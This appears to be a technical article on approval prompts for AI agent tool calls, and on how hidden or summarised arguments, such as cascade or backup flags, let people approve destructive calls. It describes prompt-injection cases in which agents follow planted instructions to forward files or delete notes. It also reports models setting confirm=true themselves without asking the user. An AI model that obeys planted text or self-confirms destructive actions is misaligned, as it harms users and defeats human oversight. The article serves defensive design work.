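# Destructive arguments that human reviewers do not see in LLM tool calls

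## What a person is asked to approve

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to act, for example by sending mail, editing files, querying a database or issuing a refund. The model acts by producing a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given values. Each value is an argument, such as a file path, a recipient, or a flag that switches some behaviour on or off. Many products show a person a prompt before running the call, and run it only if the person allows it. That prompt is the approval card, whether it is a dialog box, a line in a terminal or a notification on a phone.

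Whether a call does damage often depends on a single argument. The same mail tool can send a report to a colleague or leak it to a stranger, depending on the address. A destructive argument is one whose value can make a call delete, overwrite, send, pay or expose something that is hard to recover. If the approval card omits, shortens or summarizes that argument, the person approves the call without seeing the full value that could cause the damage.

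### From request to action

Before a model can call a tool, a developer has to give it a description that includes the tool's name, a sentence or two on what the tool is for, and a schema, the machine-readable list of the tool's arguments with their types, descriptions and defaults. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the rest of the process into five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with the values in that call, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another call. If a user asks about the weather in Paris, for example, the model requests `get_weather` with the location set to Paris, and the application looks up the weather. An approval step comes after the model returns the call and before the application runs its code.

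The schema defines the form of a call. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema, and a developer can restrict an argument further by listing its allowed values. Neither measure can establish that an allowed value is the right one. If a deletion tool has a `backup` argument that must be true or false, a call that sets it to `false` passes every check, even though the deletion will be permanent.

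Many tools come from outside the application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting them; according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. MCP separates the host, which is the application the user works in, from the server, which is the program that offers the tools and carries out the calls. The host fetches the list of tools from the server, passes it to the model, and forwards whatever call the model makes. (MCP documents also speak of a "client", the part of the host that talks to one particular server.)

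Asking the user for approval is mainly the host's job. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions, while servers receive only the context they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation. So a server receives the arguments but usually has no record of what the user wanted. It can still ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation, if the host supports it.

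The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, and that the client should show the user the tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid malicious or accidental data leaks. The second recommendation was already in the November 2024 version (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Both use "should" rather than "must". In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that the protocol does not require enforcement, and that 32 of the 41 open-source hosts and developer kits they examined have no approval step by default.

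When a host asks a person to approve a tool call, it normally has the call's arguments. In Anthropic's developer kit, the function that handles approvals receives the tool's name and input. OpenAI by default requests approval before sharing data with a remote MCP server, and each approval applies to only one call. It advises developers to review the requested tool and its arguments. An approval card therefore usually lacks the arguments because someone chose to leave them out or because nobody decided what the card should show.

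### The example: "Delete old records?"

Suppose that someone at a small company asks an agent to clear out old records from a database. The agent issues this call:

`delete_records(table="customers", filter="inactive = true", cascade=true, backup=false)`

The approval card contains the words "Delete old records?" and two buttons. The example is invented, but nothing in it is exotic.

| Argument | What it does | What the question conveys about it |
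|---|---|---|
| `table="customers"` | Names the table from which the tool deletes | "Records", which fits any table |
| `filter="inactive = true"` | Selects every row whose `inactive` field is true | "Old", which is a different property |
| `cascade=true` | Extends the deletion to rows in other tables that refer to the deleted ones | Nothing |
| `backup=false` | Skips the copy that the tool could save first | Nothing |

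The question leaves out three facts that a person would need. One is which records the tool will delete. It selects customer records by inactivity, but the question refers to age. A customer who signed up last month and never came back may count as inactive, while one who has been buying from the company for ten years is still active.

Another missing fact is how far the deletion spreads. Tables in a database refer to each other. For example, a row in an orders table holds the number of the customer who placed the order. With `cascade=true`, the tool follows those references and may delete orders, invoices or support tickets along with the customers. The phrase "old records" gives a reader no reason to think of invoices. The last missing fact is that the tool will keep no copy. This makes the other two matter more, because a mistaken filter may take an afternoon to fix if there is a backup,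 but without one the company may have lost its billing history.

The prompt "Delete old records?" is a problem partly because it isn't plainly false. It roughly repeats the user's request, so the user sees nothing to object to. Such text may be a fixed label that a developer wrote for the tool, or the agent's description, which is text the model writes about what a call will do and is separate from the call itself. The user learns about the same from either.

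### Three objects that should agree

It is natural to speak of "the action" that a user approved, as though there were only one. There are three objects: the call the model issued, the text the reviewer read, and the call that ran. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, make a similar division in their analysis of approval mechanisms for agents. On their account an approval can fail in what the human sees, in what the human's device signs, or in what the system executes afterwards. (Their design has the user's phone sign a digital record of the call. Plenty of products only register a click.)

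The text has to change whenever the call changes in a way that matters, though it doesn't have to reproduce the call character by character. Kodathala and colleagues state a strict version of this requirement, that different effects must produce different cards. They write that a person who reads only the agent's account approves "a description rather than the call". The example card fails the requirement because it still contains "Delete old records?" when `customers` is replaced with `temporary_logs`, or `backup=false` with `backup=true`. The reviewer can't choose between the harmless call and the ruinous one when both look the same on the screen.

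The call that runs can also differ from the text the person approved. A card might list all four arguments correctly, but the system might then run a call with a different filter, either because something changed the arguments after the click or because the approval covered the tool in general rather than this one use of it. The remedy, called binding, is to make an approval valid only for the exact tool and arguments that the person reviewed.

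Ordinary engineering can hide an argument from the reviewer without any fault or attack. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. In its example, a refund tool takes no arguments from the model because the application's code supplies the order number. The advice is sensible because it gives the model fewer chances to err, but if the approval card showed only what the model had issued, the reviewer would be approving a refund without knowing which order it was for. In such a system, the card has to show the completed call, including the values the code added.

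Fixing one of these gaps does not fix the other. A host could store the `delete_records` call exactly and run it unchanged, even though the person who approved it never saw the `cascade` argument.

### Where a harmful argument comes from

A misread task is probably the most familiar source of destructive arguments. The user in the example may have meant log entries from five years ago, but the model took "old records" to mean customers who no longer buy anything. Every argument in the call makes sense under that reading, so only the user can spot the mistake.

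In other cases the model understands the task but gets a value wrong. In one panel of tests reported in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), models completed 293 of 300 operations that the user had approved and none of the 300 that the user had denied. In one of the seven failures, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol confused a profile address with an order address. This left the job unfinished, but the same mistake in a call that went through could send a parcel to the wrong house.

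In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent obeys a line in the email telling it to forward files to an outsider. Agents are vulnerable because they read emails, web pages, issue-tracker comments and output from other tools, all of which an attacker may be able to write or influence, and because many systems place this material in the same context from which the model proposes its next call, as *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

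Yao and colleagues tried this on a toy note-keeping server. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft". The returned list included an added instruction to delete a second note, "tax records 2025". Four of the five low-cost models they tested deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. Because these models differed so much, the overall rate is a poor guide to how any other model would behave. The finding about the server is more reliable. When the server only labelled its delete tool as destructive and no one had to approve the call, all 180 attempts at the unwanted deletion succeeded.

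Another version of the server required the argument `confirm=true` before deleting anything. The models supplied it, and 127 of 169 attempts at the unwanted deletion succeeded even when the planted text did not mention the argument. For the deletion that the user had requested, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, without first asking the user. The model fills in `confirm` like any other argument, so its presence in a call is not evidence that a person agreed to the deletion.

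The host has to use the same card for all three origins because it generally can't tell them apart. A call to delete inactive customers has the same name and arguments whether the model misunderstood the user, slipped, or followed a line in somebody's email. In the test with the notes, the unwanted deletion used the same tool as the wanted one, with a different title. The agent's description doesn't identify the origin either. A model that has misread a task will describe the task as it read it, and a model influenced by planted text may well describe the call in that text's terms.

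Researchers differ in how much they distrust the agent. Yao and colleagues assume a model that may make a call the user didn't intend, working with an honest host and server. Kodathala and colleagues assume an agent that is hostile in everything it does, including what it writes to the user. The harsher assumption adds little to the design of an approval card, because both hostile agents and honest mistakes make trusted rendering necessary, which means building the card from the actual call with code the agent cannot influence. Either way, the reviewer has to compare the values in the call with what they wanted done, and doesn't need to know how a wrong value got there.

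### What approval can and cannot do

Refusing a tool call before it runs is a strong protection because it leaves nothing to undo. When Yao and colleagues ran two coding agents, Crush and Codex CLI, interactively, each showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the call.

The approval card protects only against calls that are shown on it. In Anthropic's developer kit, rules can allow a call before the approval function runs. OpenAI lets developers skip approvals for chosen tools or for an entire server. A user may also have given a standing permission, such as "always allow", that covers later calls.

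An accurate approval card does not guarantee a good decision. Kodathala and colleagues state that a human can still approve a harmful effect that the card displays accurately, and their defence does not cover people who do so knowingly. Less deliberate approvals can also be common. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers approved 43.3% of unsafe requests when they saw the exact arguments, compared with 55.0% when they saw only a short description. Some harm isn't visible in the arguments, such as when an agent sends an approved recipient a file that it built earlier from data the user had said to withhold.

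A person who sees all four arguments of `delete_records` might still press "Allow". They may be in a hurry, not know what `cascade` does, or believe that the company has no further use for inactive customers. But a colleague who knows the database could notice the problem from the full call. If the prompt showed only "Delete old records?", that colleague would have no more reason to refuse than anyone else.

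## Finding the arguments that can do damage

The designer of an approval card can highlight the dangerous part of a call only if they know which part that is. Yao and colleagues offer a workable test for whole tools, which counts a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The harm usually comes from one or two arguments, so the designer has to repeat the test for each argument in the schema.

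Searching for words like "delete" is not enough. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that flagged tools by their verbs, descriptions, labels and confirmation code, and it missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 code repositories whose tools they listed in full. Language models that read the code did better. Two of them agreed on whether a tool was destructive for 89% of tools, and in the few cases where human annotators disagreed with the final label, the models had been too cautious. These figures describe whole tools, and arguments may be harder to judge. Still, it seems reasonable to have a model mark the destructive arguments first and a person who knows the tool correct its marks.

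### Going through a schema

Seven marks cover most of what a dangerous argument controls. An argument can carry more than one.

| Mark | What the argument controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the call acts on, including data it sends out | A table, a file path, an attachment |
| Breadth | How many things the call acts on | A filter, a wildcard, `recursive` |
| Recipient | Who receives something | An email address, a payee's account |
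| Amount | How much money or other resource the call uses | A refund, a number of servers to start |
| Irreversibility switch | Whether anyone can undo the effect | `backup`, `force`, `permanent` |
| Access rights | Who may read, change or run something afterwards | A user's role, a link-sharing setting |
| Executable text | Instructions that a program will run | A database query, a shell command |

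The marking itself takes five steps:

1. Take the tool definition that the server delivers to the host and list every argument, including optional ones and those nested inside other arguments.
2. For each argument, keep the others at ordinary values and look for the worst value the schema allows. If that value could do damage, give the argument every mark that fits.
3. Find out what the tool does when the argument is missing or empty.
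4. Go through the arguments in pairs and look for damage that neither does alone.
5. Store the marks in the host, together with a copy of the definition, and repeat the work when the definition changes.

Even listing the arguments can take some care. MCP tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a general format for specifying structured data. According to the Model Context Protocol schema reference, a definition may contain alternatives, conditions and references to other parts of the schema. An argument may therefore be required only when another has a certain value, or its details may be elsewhere in the file. Some schemas also accept arguments they don't list. A bare `{"type": "object"}` accepts any arguments, which is why the Model Context Protocol recommends that tools without arguments add `"additionalProperties": false`. If a schema allows unlisted arguments, only the server's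 code shows which arguments have an effect.

The worst allowed value is often far worse than the argument's name suggests. One of the protocol's own examples is a tool called `execute_sql`, which takes two text arguments, `region` and `query`. The schema only requires `query` to be text, so a valid value could read one row or remove a table. Even a plain identifier can matter. In Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, a tool of the same name for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, charges each query to the project named in `project_id`, so the value of that argument determines who pays.

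Identifiers that mean nothing to a person also need a mark. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers that need to remember something between calls now issue an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The protocol's guidance favours identifiers with no readable structure because they discourage guessing, but a person asked to approve emptying `bsk_a1b2c3` can't know what is in it. The argument still identifies the call's target, so the host has to look up what it refers to before it can show the person anything useful.

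Marks also go out of date. A server can change its tools at any time, and if it adds an optional `permanent` argument after the last review, the old marks won't cover it. The protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that servers which support change notices send them to subscribed hosts, so the host is safer comparing each newly fetched definition with the copy stored beside the marks.

### When the dangerous argument is missing

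A person who checks a call field by field looks at the values that are there. Consider this shorter version of the call from the example:

`delete_records(table="customers")`

This call looks milder than the original because it has no `cascade` or `backup=false`, but leaving out `filter` can be the most destructive option for that argument. If the tool turns the filter into a condition in a database command, a call without a filter produces a command with no condition. In SQL, the usual database language, a deletion without a condition removes every row in the table.

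A tool's schema may not show what happens when a call omits an argument. JSON Schema lets an author list a default, but the entry is only documentation, and the server's code determines the actual behavior. A schema could list `backup` as true by default while the code skips the backup unless the call sets `backup` to true. An empty filter may also behave differently from an absent one. Other defaults come from how the tool is set up, for example when a call that doesn't specify an environment runs in production.

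The reliable way to find such defaults is to read the server's code or run the tool on disposable data, leaving out one optional argument at a time. Someone who controls the tool can then make `filter` required, with an explicit value such as `"all rows"` for deleting everything, so that the dangerous choice appears in the call and a card can show it. For other people's tools, the host can record the default beside the mark and treat a missing `filter` as `"all rows"`.

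### When two harmless arguments combine

A tool that deletes a path may have a `recursive` flag, which extends the deletion to everything inside a folder. With `recursive=true` and the path of a scratch folder, the tool clears temporary files. With the top-level path `/` and no recursion, it will normally fail because the folder isn't empty. With `recursive=true` and `/`, it tries to delete everything the agent's account can reach. Reviewers would soon ignore a warning that appeared on every recursive deletion, so the warning should depend on the flag and the path together.

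Four arguments form six pairs and ten form 45, but most pairs can be checked quickly. The dangerous ones tend to combine a target or recipient with an argument that makes the effect broader, larger or permanent. An external address and a payroll spreadsheet are each ordinary, but a call that sends the spreadsheet to that address is dangerous. Currency is easy to miss. A refund of 5,000 is modest in yen and large in dollars, so a person who sees `amount=5000` without the `currency` argument doesn't know how much they are approving.

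Dangerous combinations can also span several tools, so reading any single schema will not reveal them. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on tool labels cites what developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that has all three. The post mentions a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. Marks can at least show which arguments could send data out, but deciding when to stop a dangerous sequence of calls requires rules that cover the whole session.

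### Three tools worked through

The table applies the marks to the deletion tool from the example and to two other invented but ordinary tools.

| Tool | Argument | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_records` | `table` | Target | A wrong name destroys the wrong data |
| | `filter` | Breadth; executable text | It selects the rows, its absence may select all of them, and its value is a fragment of database code |
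| | `cascade` | Breadth | It carries the deletion into tables that the call doesn't name |
| | `backup` | Irreversibility switch | `false` means that the tool saves no copy |
| `send_email` | `to` | Recipient | A wrong address discloses the message to a stranger |
| | `bcc` | Recipient | The other recipients can't see a blind copy, so none of them will notice a wrong address |
| | `body` | Target | Private text that the model copied from elsewhere leaves with the message |
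| | `attachments` | Target | A short file name can send out a very large amount of data |
| `write_file` | `path` | Target | It decides which existing file the tool may replace |
| | `content` | Executable text, for some paths | The computer may later run it if `path` names a script or a startup file |
| | `overwrite` | Irreversibility switch | `true` discards the old contents, and some tools do so when the argument is missing |
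| | `permissions` | Access rights | It can let every user of the machine read or change the file |

The email tool has no argument that makes a send irreversible, because nobody can reliably recall a sent message anyway. This makes `to` and `bcc` matter more than they would in a tool that only saved drafts. In the file tool, whether `content` is marked as dangerous depends on `path`. The same line of text is harmless in a notes file but runs as a command in a startup script, so a reviewer needs to see both arguments to judge either.

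### MCP's labels for whole tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had danger labels since March 2025, but they apply to tools rather than arguments. `readOnlyHint` is true when a tool does not modify its environment. For tools that do, `destructiveHint` is true if the changes may be destructive and false if the tool only adds things. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call has any additional effect, and `openWorldHint` indicates whether the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does. If a server omits the labels, the host should assume that the tool modifies its environment, may do so destructively, and deals with outside entities.

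The server labels a tool when it lists it, before any call is made. `delete_records` is therefore labelled destructive whether its filter selects one duplicate row or the entire customer table, and a warning based on the label looks the same in both cases. The label can help a host decide that a call needs a card, but not what the card should stress.

`readOnlyHint` has a different gap because it doesn't cover data leaks. A tool that searches a mailbox changes nothing, so the label is correct, but the search brings private messages into the model's context, and another tool may then send them out. The protocol project itself uses a mail-search tool as an example of something that is neither safe nor dangerous in isolation.

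Each server supplies its own labels, so a host can rely on them only if it trusts whoever runs the server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The specification requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the Model Context Protocol post, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered during the original discussion what use a client could make of a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

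Honest servers mislabel tools as well. Yao and colleagues considered a rule under which every host asks for approval unless a tool is labeled read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of their pairings of a destructive tool with a host, the call would still run unapproved, because the tool had such a label and the server had no confirmation step of its own. Labels currently matter less than this suggests, since a destructive label changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts they examined. Many servers also omit the labels. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, though the margin of error is wide (43% to 88%).

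An unknown server also supplies the names and descriptions of its tools' arguments, and nothing forces its code to match them. Marks based on that text alone are provisional. Until somebody has read the code or tested the tool, it is safer to treat every argument as potentially destructive.

### Proposals for finer labels

The current Model Context Protocol specification has no standard way to mark an individual argument as dangerous. Its tools page describes only one argument-level annotation, `x-mcp-header`, which copies a value into the header of a web request so that network equipment can route the request without reading its body. The specification advises against using it for passwords and other sensitive values because intermediaries can see the header.

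*SEP-1862*, a proposal by the GitHub user SamMorrowDrums (2025), comes closer. It gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete. The tool's label has to cover the worst case, so users get warnings about harmless reads. Under the proposal, the host could send the tool's name and intended arguments to the server before making the call, and the server would return labels for that operation. For `action="read"`, the server would label the operation read-only.

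This would distinguish reading from deleting, but not deleting one row from deleting a table, because `destructiveHint` has only two values and both deletions are destructive. An untrusted server could also return a false reply as easily as it could supply a false label. The host would have to send the arguments to the server before the user had seen them, although the protocol recommends showing inputs first to prevent leaks. That may be acceptable for a trusted file server, but if an argument contained a secret, the server would receive it before the user could object.

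The proposal reached draft status in February 2026. The Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October 2026, doesn't include it or two broader proposals, one on sensitivity labels and one on labels for governance. A Model Context Protocol interest group is still discussing whether labels should change from one call to the next, and whether the protocol needs a richer vocabulary or only a few well-defined hints.

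For now, builders have to mark for themselves which arguments can do damage. An organisation that runs both the host and the server can put these marks in `_meta`, a field MCP reserves for such additions, but another vendor's host won't be able to interpret them. For servers outside the organisation's control, the marks belong in the host.

### Which actions practitioners refuse

Marks don't show which dangers users care about most. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% to email or other personal information, and 56.1% to root or sudo, which gives a program full control of a machine. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, although 69.2% were less likely to allow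 file deletion than other requests.

Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, but the refusals also covered some kinds of reading, such as looking at sensitive data. A host that skipped approval for every tool labelled read-only could let an agent search a mailbox without asking, which more than half of these respondents said they would never permit. It makes sense to record how sensitive a target is as well as what the tool does to it.

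Deletion may rank lower because people can often recover from it, whereas no backup can undo a leak. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission prompts should show whether and how the user can reverse an action. A host can show this only if someone has already found the arguments that make an action irreversible and checked that the backup exists.

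Clearly bounded access also made 81.3% of respondents more willing to agree, and interviewees were wary of wildcards and of access outside the working folder. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive even though it was running in a confined environment. Another had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too.

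When asked how they handle requests, 31.8% of respondents said they check the named file and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. A flag such as `backup=false` is in neither place, so a reviewer with these habits could easily miss it. The answers are self-reported and come from volunteers in software work, so they are a weak guide to how someone like an accounts clerk would treat a payment.

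Another 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task they had given the agent. Marks on a schema can't show whether a request fits the task, because `delete_records` has the same arguments with the same marks whether the user asked for a clean-up or a sales report.

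## How arguments go missing from the approval screen

A reviewer can judge whether a call fits the task only if the approval card shows the call's arguments. Cards commonly fail to show them in one of five ways. The table shows how each fault could affect the card for the earlier `delete_records` call, which deletes inactive customers with `cascade=true` and `backup=false`.

| Display fault | What the card might contain |
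|---|---|
| No arguments | `delete_records` and two buttons |
| Arguments only after the call has run | The same card, with all four arguments appearing in the conversation once the rows are gone |
| Some fields left out | `table: customers` and `filter: inactive = true` |
| Long values cut or folded away | `table: customers` and a closed section labelled "Details" |
| A summary in place of the values | "Delete old records?" |

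A developer can find most of these faults by issuing two calls that differ in one argument and comparing their approval cards before approving or rejecting either one. Each fault also has its own causes and signs.

### No arguments at all

An approval card that shows only the tool's name is the easiest to build, because one layout fits every tool, however many arguments it takes, and nothing overflows. For a tool without arguments, the name may be enough.

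When the approval card shows only the tool name `delete_records`, the reviewer can see that records will be deleted but not which ones. They can only decide whether they trust the agent with the tool in general, which is closer to giving standing permission than to reviewing a call. The fault is easy to spot because any two calls to the same tool produce identical cards.

### Arguments shown only after the call has run

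Many hosts keep a record of completed calls in the conversation, and a developer may build that record first and treat the approval prompt as a brief interruption before it. A host may also have a good reason to withhold arguments from some code until the user approves the call. In May 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that, when a tool needs approval, an app's widget (the small interface the app displays in the conversation) receives the tool's input only after the user approves the call (OpenAI, 2026). A host can delay the widget's input in this way and still list the arguments in its own prompt, but they will be missing if the prompt relies on code that has to wait for approval.

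The reviewer then sees the arguments only after the call has run, when it is too late to refuse. Testers can easily miss this fault because, after clicking "Allow", they will find every argument in the conversation and may conclude that the display works. They therefore have to check what the prompt shows before they approve the call.

### Some fields left out

Some omissions protect the user, because a password on an approval card could end up in a screenshot or on a shared screen. PebbleFlow's *Control what the AI can do*, a guide to an AI agent product, describes a card that strips passwords and access keys from the arguments but has a switch for showing the original data. Other arguments may be missing because a developer left out fields that looked technical, such as `cascade`, or wrote the card for the first version of a tool and did not update it when the server added an argument.

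A partial list can mislead more than an empty card because nothing on it shows that it is incomplete. A careful reviewer could check the table and the filter, find both correct, and approve a cascading deletion without a backup. To find missing fields, a tester can issue a call that sets every optional and nested argument, then compare the card with the host's log of the call. The test should include empty values, since some cards omit them.

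### Long values cut or folded away

An email body or a database query can run to hundreds of lines, and a card that showed all of it could push the buttons off the screen. Cloudscape, Amazon Web Services' design system, advises designers to put parameters in an expandable section, which "keeps the dialog compact by default". It puts a command too long for the title in a code block underneath.

Reviewers have to click once to see a folded value. Those who focus on the command or title, like a quarter of the people surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, may never do so.

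Cutting a value short is riskier because what remains can look complete. Suppose the filter were `inactive = true OR created < '2025-01-01'`. The second half adds every customer whose record was created before 2025, including active ones. If the card stops after `inactive = true`, it shows a smaller, plausible deletion. Shortening a path causes a similar problem, since the beginning shows which disk or account the call affects and the end shows which file.

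To reveal this fault, testers need long values that differ only in the middle or at the end, as well as long lists, such as forty email recipients. They should also test on the smallest screen people use to approve calls, because a value that fits on a monitor may not fit on a phone.

### A summary in place of the values

Raw arguments are hard to read, especially for someone who does not program, so designers often put a plain sentence on the approval screen. PebbleFlow's design shows the agent's own one-line account of its intent first and the arguments in a section below. Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, part of a standard for connecting code editors with AI agents, gives the permission prompt a title that is separate from the tool call. Both designs keep the arguments, but a developer who displayed only the sentence or the title would hide the argument values from the reviewer.

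A reviewer cannot check a summary of a tool call without seeing the argument values. Trusted rendering avoids this weakness. A summary can still be useful alongside the values. In the coding agent Crush, for example, the change *feat(permissions): pretty-print MCP JSON* adds a call's arguments as indented text below the description in the permission dialog.

A tester can detect a fixed label by comparing the summaries of two calls with different arguments, because the label stays the same. If a model writes the summary, its wording may change between runs even with the same arguments, so a different summary doesn't prove that it reflects the arguments. The tester has to check whether the changed value appears in it.

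### The Cursor regression of July and August 2026

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can call tools on MCP servers. In the summer of 2026, users reported that its approval prompts no longer showed the arguments of those calls. The main discussion is a Cursor forum thread, *Can not see call args in mcp tool calls*. The user who opened it had already complained that earlier versions displayed arguments incompletely, and wrote that version 3.10 displayed none, even for custom tools that move or delete files. Another user wrote that they could only "approve and pray" or refuse the call and make the agent explain itself first.

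The problem was particularly serious for people who let the agent query a database. In *Execute_sql not showing SQL code for review, until after it runs*, a user reported that Cursor asked for permission to run SQL but let them open the SQL only after it had run. Another user, in *Reading content of mcp tool calls*, could see only the tool's name and the buttons to allow or deny the call. This user's database server was read-only, and they could not imagine allowing writes without being able to review the calls.

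In Cursor's Auto-review mode, users got a summary instead. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks software releases, reproduces Cursor's description of how the mode works. Calls on an allowlist run immediately, and calls that can be sandboxed run in a confined environment. The rest go to a classifier, which allows the call, tries another approach or asks the user.

One user in the main forum thread reported that when the classifier stopped an MCP call, the approval prompt showed only the agent's review text. The call would create a document, which the user wanted to read first, but the text contained only the type of operation and a note that it had a side effect. In this mode, a call reaches a person only if no automatic step has cleared it, so reviewers could not see the arguments of the calls that most needed checking.

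Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and called it "a known regression, not intended". They said a change to how the editor displays tool calls had removed the arguments from the approval prompt. They added that switching the conversation to "Detailed" would not help, because that setting affects only how completed calls are grouped. Cursor's documentation still described an arrow beside the tool's name that users could click to see the arguments, but staff acknowledged that the arrow was missing.

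The version details in users' posts show how long the fault lasted:

| Version | Build date in 2026 | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | Not given | No arguments visible |
| 3.11.19 | 12 July | SQL visible only after the call had run |
| 3.12.17 | 17 July | Only the tool's name, with no way to expand it |
| 3.13.25 | 28 July | Fault still present |
| 3.14.7 | 30 July | Fault still present, on macOS and on Ubuntu |
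| 3.15.6 | 6 August | Fault still present |
| 3.15.12 | 7 August | Fault gone, on the nightly track |

The last row is the best evidence of a fix. It comes from one user on the nightly track, which receives new builds early. Staff had earlier said in the thread that the fault was unresolved in 3.14 and that they had no timeline for a fix. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026) lists the stable channel on the faulty 3.15.6 on 11 August and on 3.15.19 the next day. If 3.15.19 kept the fix from 3.15.12, Cursor probably fixed the prompt for most users on 12 August, about a month after the July reports. A team that depends on the prompt can check its own copy with a harmless call.

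Cursor's prompts had failed in similar ways before. In *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*, about an October 2025 version, staff explained that the prompt could show a generic placeholder until the tool's real name loaded, and advised waiting a moment before approving. In *Missing Tool Name in Agent Approval Dialog*, a user of a January 2026 version reported a blank space where the tool's name and arguments should have been. Staff advised the user to rely on the chat to work out which tool was about to run.

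### Asking the agent to state the call first

Staff gave similar advice in the summer of 2026 and described it as a stopgap. They advised users to keep risky tools off "Always Run", so that every call stops for approval, and to ask the agent to state the exact SQL or other arguments in chat before making the call. They also recommended restricting servers to read-only access where the server supports it.

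A statement in chat helps when an agent has misread the task, which is a common problem. The agent will probably state the query it intends to run, so the user can see that the query would delete the wrong rows. Someone asked to approve `delete_records` would at least have a chance to notice `backup=false`.

Staff suggested reading the SQL in chat and skipping the call if it was wrong, but this checks only the statement shown in chat. The model writes that statement first and generates the call separately, and the advice includes no step that compares the two. A model may shorten a long query for the chat, copy a value wrongly, or revise the query after the user has agreed to it. If planted text has influenced the call, it may influence the statement too. In the affected versions, the user couldn't detect a mismatch before the call ran because the approval prompt didn't contain the arguments.

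Faults outside the approval screen can also leave a tool call without its arguments. In *MCP tool arguments not forwarded to server*, a Cursor user reported that every argument arrived at the server undefined in version 3.12.30, although the same setup had worked in 3.11.25. In *allMcpTool schema missing arguments field*, a user found that the tool definition given to the agent had no field for arguments, so agents made calls without them.

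These are individual reports, and a server would normally reject a call that lacks a required argument. But if `filter` were optional, an agent could state the correct filter in chat while the server received a request to delete the whole table.

One user thought of having the agent write each call to a file for inspection before running it. This would leave a better record but have the same weakness, because the agent would write the file.

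Read-only access is the strongest part of the staff's advice, because it limits the damage no matter what the agent writes. When the database needs a change, the user can ask the agent for the SQL, read it, and run it themselves in a separate database program. That way they run exactly what they reviewed, though the agent saves them less work. Keeping tools off "Always Run" is also worthwhile, since even an approval prompt that doesn't show the arguments lets a person stop an unexpected call.

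### The same fault in Jan and jp

Two smaller open-source projects have had similar faults. Jan, a desktop application for running language models, apparently did not show arguments in its approval dialog until the summer of 2025. Release notes copied by NewReleases, a site that collects them, list one change that added parameters to the dialog and another that made them scrollable, presumably because long ones did not fit.

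The change that added the parameters also moved the dialog's automatic focus to "Always Allow", which Jan (2025) presented as a way to make work smoother. The Enter key normally activates the focused button, so a person who pressed Enter out of habit would give standing permission and might not see the arguments of later calls. In May 2026, Jan (2026) replaced the dialog with a panel inside the conversation that, by its own account, shows the exact arguments before the user accepts or denies the call.

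jp, a command-line program for working with language models, uses a formatter to turn a call's arguments into readable text. As a precaution, it always ran the formatter after the user had approved the call, so the readable arguments appeared too late for the user to review them. A change recorded by Coveralls (2025), a test-coverage service, let users see the raw arguments before approval, but only if they pressed `p` at the prompt.

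In May 2026, jp's developer added a setting that runs the formatter before the approval prompt (Coveralls, 2026). It is off by default for tools that need approval. The developer's notes describe this as the safe choice, probably because a formatter is itself code and would run before the user had agreed to anything. The default guards against a harmful formatter, but it also means the reviewer doesn't see the readable arguments before deciding whether to approve the call.

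The new setting also withheld arguments that jp prints as plain JSON or as a function call. The project addressed this problem in a later change. Its tests ran only 6 of the 101 lines of code added in May, so they were unlikely to catch a mistake in what the reviewer sees.

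## What studies show about displaying arguments and history

Putting missing arguments back on an approval card protects users only if reviewers read them and refuse more of the harmful calls. Hossain and colleagues tested this with human reviewers, using four versions of the card. The simplest contained a short description of the action. The most elaborate was their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which also shows what the call would do given the agent's earlier steps.

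### Four approval cards compared

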